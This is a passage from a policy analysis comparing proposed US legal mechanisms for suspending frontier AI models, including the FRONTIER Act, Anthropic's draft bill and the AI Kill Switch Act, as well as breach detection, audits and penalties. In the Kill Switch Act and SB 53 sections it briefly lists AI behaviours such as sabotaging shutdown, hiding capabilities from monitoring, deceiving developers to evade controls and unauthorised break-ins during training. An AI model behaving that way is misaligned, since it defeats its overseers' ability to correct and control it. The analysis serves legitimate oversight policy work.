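The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If the secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would still lapse on day 45. To stop the release for longer, the secretary would need to make written findings and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order any number of times, with new findings each time.

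Such an order would have given Anthropic more guidance than it had in June. The order must list the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. It can also be narrow. For example, the secretary could suspend only a model's answers to cybersecurity requests until the developer added a better classifier. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions, and would have 14 days to answer a request to do so.

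The bill is much weaker on court review. Until the secretary issues a final order, a court could hear only claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse, there would be no final order, so it seems no court could ever decide whether the suspension was justified. June's suspension lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days. The government might not tell the public about such an order either, since the secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would get a copy of the provisional order within three days.

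A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days but would have no deadline for ruling. Courts can usually suspend a government decision during a case if the challenger will probably win, but under the bill the judge could suspend the order only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A 90-day order might easily expire before the judge rules. Congress could fix this by letting developers challenge a provisional order after a few days and by allowing ordinary interim relief.

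The bill would also make section 8 the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of June, because Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, not a catastrophe. An official could send a similar letter by claiming a smaller danger, leaving the developer with fewer protections than in a real emergency. The clause should cover any order that takes a model away from users because of what it might help someone do. Ordinary export rules could still apply to chips and weights.

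These details may change when Trahan publishes the full text of her revised bill.

### An order that only a judge can grant

The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. The draft is private, so the public knows it only through press and law-firm accounts. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the draft, officials couldn't suspend a model themselves even if they had determined that it posed an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend it, and no other agency could act.

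The harm threshold has the same figures as the FRONTIER Act's, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But Baker Botts describes a shorter list of causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. If that account is complete, the government couldn't use the law to stop a model that helped people make nerve gas, though the omission would be easy to correct.

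Baker Botts also notes that no reported incident has caused harm on this scale. The government could still use the power, since the test concerns what a model might do, but the lack of incidents suggests that it would have to argue from predictions. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the law would also apply to Anthropic.

The public accounts give no standard of proof, deadline or maximum length for the judge's order, so ordinary court rules would presumably apply. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order the same day and, in urgent cases, without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the government must normally show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely, and that the balance of hardships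 and the public interest favour the injunction. Private parties usually have to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal government doesn't. A wrongly stopped developer would therefore probably bear its own losses under this design too.

Charlie Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, The Straits Times reports. It is weaker when hours matter, but it gives better protection against an official who acts on bad evidence or a grudge. The framework Anthropic offered Congress in June included the option of provisional emergency remedies, which would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld them. The October draft, as reported, leaves that option out, which suits a company that has already had two models taken down.

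### Orders after an incident, and a duty of care

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after something had gone wrong. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four kinds of incident:

- A model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
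- A model hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Once the homeland security secretary determined that one of these had happened, he or she could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

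The casualty and damage figures are well below the FRONTIER Act's. That is reasonable, because officials would be responding to harm that had already happened rather than predicting it. But the order has no expiry date. The bill also sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the secretary to give the company written reasons.

The Senate negotiators' draft would give AI developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the negotiators hadn't settled how much power officials would have, Stan reported in September.

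A duty of care would help officials decide whether to stop a release, though it wouldn't stop one by itself. If a developer can't produce test records for a dangerous model within a day or two, officials have more reason to worry. But they could be misled if they judge a model's danger by how careful its developer was. A careful company may still have built a dangerous model, and a breach of the duty shouldn't be enough for an emergency order, because the model may be harmless.

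### How much proof

At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. In federal rules for suspending government contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than proof that something is more likely than not. A low standard makes sense on the first evening, when nobody has had time to run tests, but less sense a month later. Congress could require a reasonable belief for the first few days and, after that, proof that the danger is more likely real than not.

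The bills also specify how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers $5 million a day for 18 days, or $90 million in total. To be worth that cost, it would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion loss by at least nine percentage points. For a $100 billion loss, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Officials should therefore need less certainty when the possible harm is greater.

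The calculation depends on how much the suspension lowers the chance of harm. If attackers can get equally good help from another model, the suspension may barely lower it. An official asking for an order should therefore have to show what harm the suspension would prevent, as well as what the model can do.

### The facts of June 2026 under each design

The table assumes that each law was in force when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

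| Date | Drug-style licence | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release only if approved | Release | Release | Release |
| 12 June | An official may suspend the approval | Secretary can take the models offline that evening | Department asks a judge, and the models stay online until a ruling | No listed incident, so the models stay online |
| 13 June | Company asks for a hearing | Company asks for a hearing | Judge can hold an emergency hearing | No change |
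| 26 June | Suspension may continue | Order may continue | A temporary order ends unless extended | No change |
| 13 July | Suspension may continue | Deadline for the secretary's decision | Any extended temporary order has already ended | No change |
| 20 July | Suspension may continue | Provisional order has lapsed unless a final order replaced it | No change without an injunction | No change |

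Under a licensing system, the result would have depended mostly on what officials thought of the model before release. Anthropic says the government approved the release and that CAISI judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the agency would probably have issued a licence, and Amazon would still have found the jailbreak. Officials would then have faced the same decision they did on 12 June. If officials had instead found the jailbreak during the review, they could have held the model back until Anthropic fixed it, without interrupting anyone's work.

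Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick alone could have taken the models offline on Friday evening, but only if he had determined, at least provisionally, that Amazon's technique created a catastrophic risk. He could plausibly have determined this if the jailbreak unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos, as the officials said, but not on Anthropic's account of what happened.

The bill is unclear about Anthropic's main argument, that weaker models could do the same work. It counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic, because anyone could use Kimi K2.7. But its exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model", so Lutnick could argue that what other models can do is irrelevant. Congress should clarify whether help available from other models counts as publicly available.

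If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, Lutnick could have taken until 13 July to decide. A final order issued that day would have lasted until 11 October, nearly four months after the models went down. But the models would probably have come back around the same time as they did, because Anthropic had a new classifier by the end of June. The order would also have had to specify which repair was sufficient, and that might have saved a few days of negotiation.

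Under Anthropic's draft, the department's lawyers would have had to find a judge on Friday evening and show that a catastrophe could happen soon. If they had only a demonstration involving a few known flaws, the judge would probably have refused, and neither model would have gone offline. With sworn statements from Amazon and the five other companies that officials mentioned, they might have won a temporary order, which would have expired on 26 June, or on 10 July with an extension. The judge would also have wanted separate evidence about Mythos 5, since that model's danger didn't depend on the jailbreak.

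The Kill Switch Act would have left both models online throughout, because it excludes structured tests like Amazon's and nobody had reported a death or large loss. The Senate draft is too vague to tell whether the models would have stayed online. Anthropic would have shown its classifiers and test records as proof of reasonable care, but no public text specifies whether officials could block a model already on sale.

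Much of the harm from a mistaken order falls on customers, but most of the designs give them no role. The June shutdown frustrated companies across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would at least make the developer notify users of an order and its likely effects. A statute could also let customers submit evidence of what they would lose and allow a hospital or power company to keep using the model under supervision.

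### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away liberty or property, but officials can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, partly because operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), it ruled against New York for suspending a racehorse trainer under a law that didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing.

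The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit would probably satisfy these cases. *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and decision after regulators suspended a bank official. But a grand jury had already found probable cause to charge him with a crime, whereas nobody outside the government would have checked the evidence behind a provisional order. An AI company could also argue that a month is a large part of a leading model's commercial life. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) would require courts to weigh the company's loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act.

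The Kill Switch Act is more open to challenge. The same secretary who issued the order would reconsider it, without a hearing, and could refuse to change it by not responding. The company might not know what evidence it had to answer until the appeals court acted. Requiring written reasons within a day and a hearing within two weeks would remove much of this weakness without slowing the original order.

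### Prior restraint, and whether a model's answers are speech

A government order that blocks speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and courts rarely allow one. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. If a model's answers are speech, courts might apply the same test to an order that takes the model offline.

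Courts haven't settled whether stopping a model's release would restrict protected speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and found export licensing of it to be a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case but never issued a new one. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

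A developer would argue that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because people read them as they read a book, and because its employees decided how the model should respond. The government would reply that no person wrote or approved a particular answer, and that working attack code is a tool rather than speech. The developer's argument seems fairly strong for a political essay and much weaker for a program that breaks into a hospital's computers. A complete shutdown would stop both, so it would be harder to defend than an order limited to dangerous tasks. Users might also sue, since the First Amendment protects a right to receive information.

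The government could still win even if the answers are speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok affected speech and upheld it on national security grounds. But the Court focused on TikTok's data collection, and the law wasn't aimed at particular messages. An order against instructions for making a weapon is aimed at the answers' content, so a court might apply a stricter test.

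*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would matter most for the choice between designs. The case concerned a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly, bear the burden of proof and keep any restraint before the ruling short. If judges applied these requirements to AI models, Anthropic's draft would fit them well. The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable to challenge because it could keep a model offline for 45 days without a judge's involvement. A licensing law would be even more vulnerable unless it gave the agency a short deadline and clear criteria. Courts might decide that *Freedman* doesn't apply to safety regulation, but a drafter can avoid the problem by providing for early court review.

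Developers may also challenge a new law before anyone enforces it. When xAI challenged Colorado's AI discrimination law, a judge paused enforcement pending a ruling on the company's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado then replaced the law before any court ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Drafters can therefore learn little from the case. Congress should at least write the statute so that the rest of it survives if a court strikes down the power to stop a release.

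### How far judges defer to officials

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A court would therefore decide for itself what "imminent catastrophic risk" means, which gives Congress another reason to define the term carefully.

Judges defer more to agencies on facts, particularly scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told courts to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, a judge could overturn a final order if the secretary had ignored important evidence or given no sensible explanation, but not merely because the judge would have decided differently.

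Judicial deference doesn't help the government much if it has no evidence. In March 2026, the judge hearing Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply chain designation examined the claim that the company could interfere with Claude once the military was using it. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't access, change or shut down the model inside secure government systems. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence to the contrary, and the court found the technical claim unsubstantiated, according to Jones Walker. Whether a jailbreak gives attackers new abilities is a harder question, but a judge would approach it the same way, by asking what the government had tested.

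The FRONTIER Act discourages such tests in one respect. The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so a secretary who never published any would never need an assessment. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods and require an assessment for every order that lasts more than a week.

### Classified evidence and neutral experts

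Officials may have learned from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service is using a jailbreak. They can't put that message in a public file, but without it their order to stop a release may look baseless. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms, but not to see the classified evidence.

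The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary, at a hearing, to give the developer "all information" on which the order relied, with no exception for secrets. If the best evidence came from an intelligence source, an official would have to reveal the source or leave the evidence out. A workable rule would give the company an unclassified summary and let a lawyer with a security clearance see the rest. In a case involving Anthropic, for example, the judge could hold a sealed hearing with the company's cleared lawyer present but not its engineers. The lawyer would have trouble judging the technical claims alone, so the company should be able to have a cleared expert there too.

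Even then, judges should base their decisions on public evidence where they can. The Supreme Court did this in the TikTok case, where it declined to rely on the classified material the government filed.

Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, but finding one during an emergency would take too long. The court could keep a list of perhaps 20 specialists in cybersecurity, biology and AI testing, who would have security clearances and disclose any ties to developers. CAISI's staff could testify for the government but couldn't serve as neutral experts, because they work for the department asking for the order. The list would be hard to fill because so many qualified people work for AI developers, but retired staff and scientists from national laboratories and universities would help.

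A statute could also require the developer to keep the disputed version of the model and give the court's expert access to it for testing within 12 hours. In June, an expert could have spent the weekend running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and several competing models. By Monday, the judge would have had an independent answer to the main factual question.

### Whether courts are too slow or too unskilled

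Critics of a judge-first law can point out that a cyberattack may spread in hours, while officials would have to find lawyers, prepare sworn statements and explain the technology to a judge who may never have used it. The judge could also be too easily impressed by a company's engineers, or grant whatever the government asks for fear of being blamed for an attack.

Courts can rule quickly. The 1971 newspaper case went from the first restraining order to a Supreme Court decision in 15 days. In Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon designation, the hearing took place on 24 March (Tech Policy Press, *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*), and the judge had blocked the government's action by 27 March (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Both periods are much shorter than the 30 days the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary.

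The appeals court in Washington took longer and disagreed. It refused emergency relief in Anthropic's parallel case on 8 April and scheduled arguments for 19 May, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026). Even an expedited case can leave a company waiting about six weeks for a hearing, so a statute that relies on courts should give them deadlines.

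The worry that judges lack the skill for this is partly right. They would struggle to estimate the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic, but so would a commerce secretary, and a judge would have the advantage of hearing both sides under oath. The judge would also only have to decide whether the government had shown that the model could do something dangerous, that other available models couldn't do the same, and that a smaller restriction wouldn't be enough, which is a narrower job than designing AI policy.

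The best reply is to let an official act first, but only briefly. The secretary could suspend a model for 72 hours on a reasonable belief that it posed a catastrophic risk. The suspension would then end unless a judge extended it, with the burden of proof on the government. Under this rule, the models would still have gone offline on the evening of Friday 12 June, but without a judge's approval they would have come back on Monday 15 June, after three days instead of 18.

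Suppose officials act on 20 alarms over several years, and 18 are false. If every suspension lasts 45 days, users lose 810 days of access to false alarms. If a judge ends each mistaken suspension after three days, they lose 54. In the two real emergencies, the models go offline just as quickly either way. Judges would sometimes be wrong too, and might release a dangerous model because the government couldn't prove its case in three days. The statute could reduce that risk by letting a judge extend the suspension once, for up to 14 days, if the government had already started a named test that would settle the question.

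## Finding breaches and penalising them

Officials can easily check whether a developer has obeyed an order to withdraw a model, because anyone can try to use it. Most other duties concern what happens inside a company. If a developer skips a safety test, or its model breaks into someone's website during training, the employees involved may be the only people who know. A law therefore needs to give officials ways to detect breaches, and to set penalties severe enough that companies would rather comply than risk being caught.

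### How a regulator finds out

The easiest evidence to get is the documents that developers have to publish. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model. Anyone can see when a document is missing, but a report doesn't show whether the developer ran the tests it describes. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator might still obtain it.

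California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague promise to test "periodically" is safer for the company than a precise one. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.

Officials should learn of the worst incidents quickly through incident reports, but only if the law defines an incident broadly enough. An AI-related breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June 2026, but the Australian government received a report of it only in September. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Yet it counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, only if somebody dies or is hurt. It also covers catastrophic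 harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 usually wouldn't require a developer to report a break-in that injured nobody. If an incident did have to be reported, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law allows the office to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments or the victim.

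A shorter deadline wouldn't fix this. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but Illinois uses the same narrow definition as California. The FRONTIER Act's definition is wider, covering loss of control even without an injury, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A drafter could go further and require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's computers, including during training and testing, and to tell the victim. The law should also require developers to check their logs regularly. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks has longer to report.

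Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

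These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Contractors lost their protection when legislators amended the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. This is a serious gap because many red-teamers are contractors.

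SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may not tempt an engineer who holds millions of dollars in company stock.

Outsiders can also complain. California and Illinois let the public report incidents, and the European Commission has opened three complaint routes into its AI Office, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026). The newest is for companies that build products on another company's model. These companies are well placed to notice when a safeguard stops working. Two of the three routes require complainants to give their names, which may deter anyone who depends on the developer for work.

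Finally, officials can test a model themselves. They might find that a safeguard is much weaker than the developer claims, but they wouldn't find a break-in during training six months earlier, or learn how the company uses a model it hasn't released. They also need to know that the version they test is the one customers get. Buying an ordinary subscription under another name is a simple way to check.

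### The laws compared

Three states and the European Union have enacted laws of this kind. California has added two more on the people who do the auditing.

| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Duties in force, first incident summary due in 2027 |
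| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state designates expert auditors | Government Operations Agency | Auditor loses its designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Scheme not yet running |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and stay independent | Same agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | Removal from the register, plus any penalty after referral | 1 January 2029 | Scheme not yet running |
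| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Document models; for the most capable, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Information requests in August 2026 |

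SB 53 has been in force for most of a year (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), but outsiders can't easily judge how well it works because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary, due in 2027, will combine the incidents without naming anyone. Ziosi and her co-authors see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and they warn that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

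Legislators in California and New York cut their maximum penalties by 90%. An amendment to SB 53 lowered California's from $10 million to $1 million. New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) to $1 million and $3 million (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). New York does not allow private lawsuits under the RAISE Act. Reports under the Act go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the people who read them work for a different body from the lawyers who can sue.

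The civil penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large developers. California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't. If Birch, the invented laboratory with rich investors and no revenue, lost control of a dangerous model and didn't report it, SB 53's civil penalty section would not apply.

California, New York and Illinois require disclosure, but none of them requires developers to let the government test a model before release. Developers may wait until release day to publish even the transparency report. Illinois also requires developers to give a private auditor access, but mostly to records. The EU can demand access to a particular model, but developers don't have to offer every new model for testing before they sell it. A mandatory period of government access before release therefore exists only in proposals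 such as Senator Warner's bill.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has the strongest powers of any enforcer in the table. The AI Office handles general-purpose models directly, while responsibility for other AI systems is split among several bodies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its powers build on one another:

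- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* reproduces the text.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU. The developer may have to provide technical access, including source code.
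- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for breaking its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a required measure.

If the Commission suspected that a developer had exaggerated the strength of its biology classifier, it could ask for the test records, send in experts if the records looked inadequate, order the developer to fix the problem, and fine it if it refused. The Commission can impose the fine without going to court, although the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce it. An American attorney general with the same suspicion would have to persuade a court to impose any penalty.

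The Commission could use these enforcement powers from 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It started that month with information requests, the mildest of the four. A new implementing regulation, published on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, sets out how the Commission obtains access to models, brings in independent experts, and opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine.

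It is still unclear how often the Commission will use the stronger powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced, with a small team for the riskiest models and even fewer qualified outside evaluators. Developers are watching whether information requests become routine or remain exceptional. Routine requests would be better for finding breaches, because a regulator that asks only when it is suspicious will miss companies that hide problems well. Illinois partly addresses the funding problem by letting its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of running the law.

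### Audits by private firms

An auditor can look for breaches that officials would not see from outside the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. From 2028, an outside firm must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. The auditor can read unredacted records, so it could discover that a test described in a public report never took place.

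A yearly audit may not uncover an incident until almost a year after it happened, and is less likely to find one that nobody wrote down. It also checks whether the developer followed the rules, so a developer could pass and still release a dangerous model.

Another weakness of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is that the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and may also redact the report when the attorney general asks to see it. The Act allows redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the developer must keep the full report. Still, the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, shouldn't have to rely on a version edited by the possible defendant. A law should give the enforcer the full report and let the developer redact only the public copy.

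Illinois legislators also argued about who could be an auditor. John Curran, the state senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in an early version of the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job, Shaw Local reported. Later amendments required competence and technical expertise. Requests from several groups shaped the amendments, including some from Anthropic, whose own compliance the audits will cover. Jeremy Kudon, who represents startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers. That objection is fairly weak for now, because the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

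TechNet's objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations. They would judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Two honest assessors could reach opposite answers, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. It is much easier to judge whether a company tested its classifier as promised. It would be safer to base penalties on specific failures, such as skipping a promised test, and to treat the assessor's overall opinion as a warning to officials.

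In all these schemes, the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor that loses a client over a harsh report may not find another. Illinois has the same rules on financial interests and fees as the FRONTIER Act, and they don't remove the pressure on auditors to be lenient.

California has tried to deter bad auditing. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate organisations with proven expertise and can suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor records. Companies do not have to use these organisations, but in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, having had an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence. Companies may therefore want an audit to help them in court, and a lenient auditor with a good reputation would help them most.

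AB 1405 will bar unregistered firms from selling audits required for compliance with California law, and will let people report misconduct by auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements, so legislators still have time to restore the waiting period before then.

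The FRONTIER Act would also require its licensed organisations to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the AI industry. The report could reveal a problem, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to act on it.

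The best evidence on how to prevent false audit reports comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire pollution auditors. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

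The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. A second team can also recheck a smoke reading more easily than a judgment about AI safety. But the results support having an agency assign and pay AI auditors, and another firm could repeat part of their work. Random assignment needs a decent number of qualified firms, which AI auditing doesn't have yet.

### Who enforces when federal law displaces state law

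Preemption determines both whose rules apply and who can go to court to enforce them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties in this area but let state attorneys general opt in to enforce the federal transparency and verification duties, alongside the US attorney general.

A second enforcer matters because the US attorney general works for the president. If a president favours one developer, the Justice Department may ignore its missing reports, but an attorney general in a state run by another party could still sue. The disadvantage is that penalties could be duplicated. If ten states each sought $1 million a day over the same missing document, the developer would face $10 million a day. The statute should let the first enforcer to sue handle the case, and let others join it without adding separate penalties.

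A company and a state could also argue over whether a duty from 2025 counts as "new" under the clause, even though Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Naming those laws would settle this. Trahan plans to revise the clause to spare stricter state laws. That would leave states with more power but invite arguments over which law is stricter, for example when one has a shorter deadline and the other a wider definition.

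California and Illinois have already written a milder alternative into their laws. If a federal law has equivalent incident-reporting rules, California can let a developer comply with those instead, so that one federal report is enough. A developer that opts in and breaks the federal rules also breaks California law, and the state attorney general can sue. Illinois has a similar arrangement for its whole Act, but only if the federal law also requires equivalent audits. Companies would have a single set of duties, and the states would keep their own enforcers without Congress displacing state law.

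### When a penalty deters

If a company cares only about money, a penalty deters it when

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from the breach

In August, Reuters cited one unnamed source who said Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $178 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's largest penalty, $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, would be about 6% of that. California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, would equal about eight minutes' revenue. Penalties come out of profit, which is much smaller than revenue, but these amounts would still be minor for a company of that size.

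The size of these penalties matters relative to the gain from a breach. Suppose a developer with the same revenue skips a required 21-day test and releases its model three weeks early. If the new model adds 5% to revenue and 30% of the extra revenue is profit, the company gains about $56 million. The table applies each law's penalty to this hypothetical breach, although none of these laws requires such a test.

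| Penalty | Maximum for this breach | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Too small even if certain |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | Too small even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties, 21 days | $21 million | Too small even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order, 21 days | $210 million | 27% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 3% |

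Enforcers might count several violations in one event, which would raise the American figures. But they rarely impose the maximum, so all the penalties are weaker than they look. The EU fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it would be smaller relative to a fast-growing company's current turnover.

The chance of being caught varies widely between duties. A regulator will almost certainly notice a missing safety framework, so even a modest daily penalty may be enough to make the developer publish one. An unreported break-in is much easier to hide. Suppose reporting one would cost a developer $30 million in lost contracts, while staying silent would carry a 20% chance of discovery, which would bring the same loss plus a penalty. Silence then has the lower expected cost unless the penalty exceeds $120 million. None of the American laws comes close to that for a single late report,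 though the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would reach it after four months.

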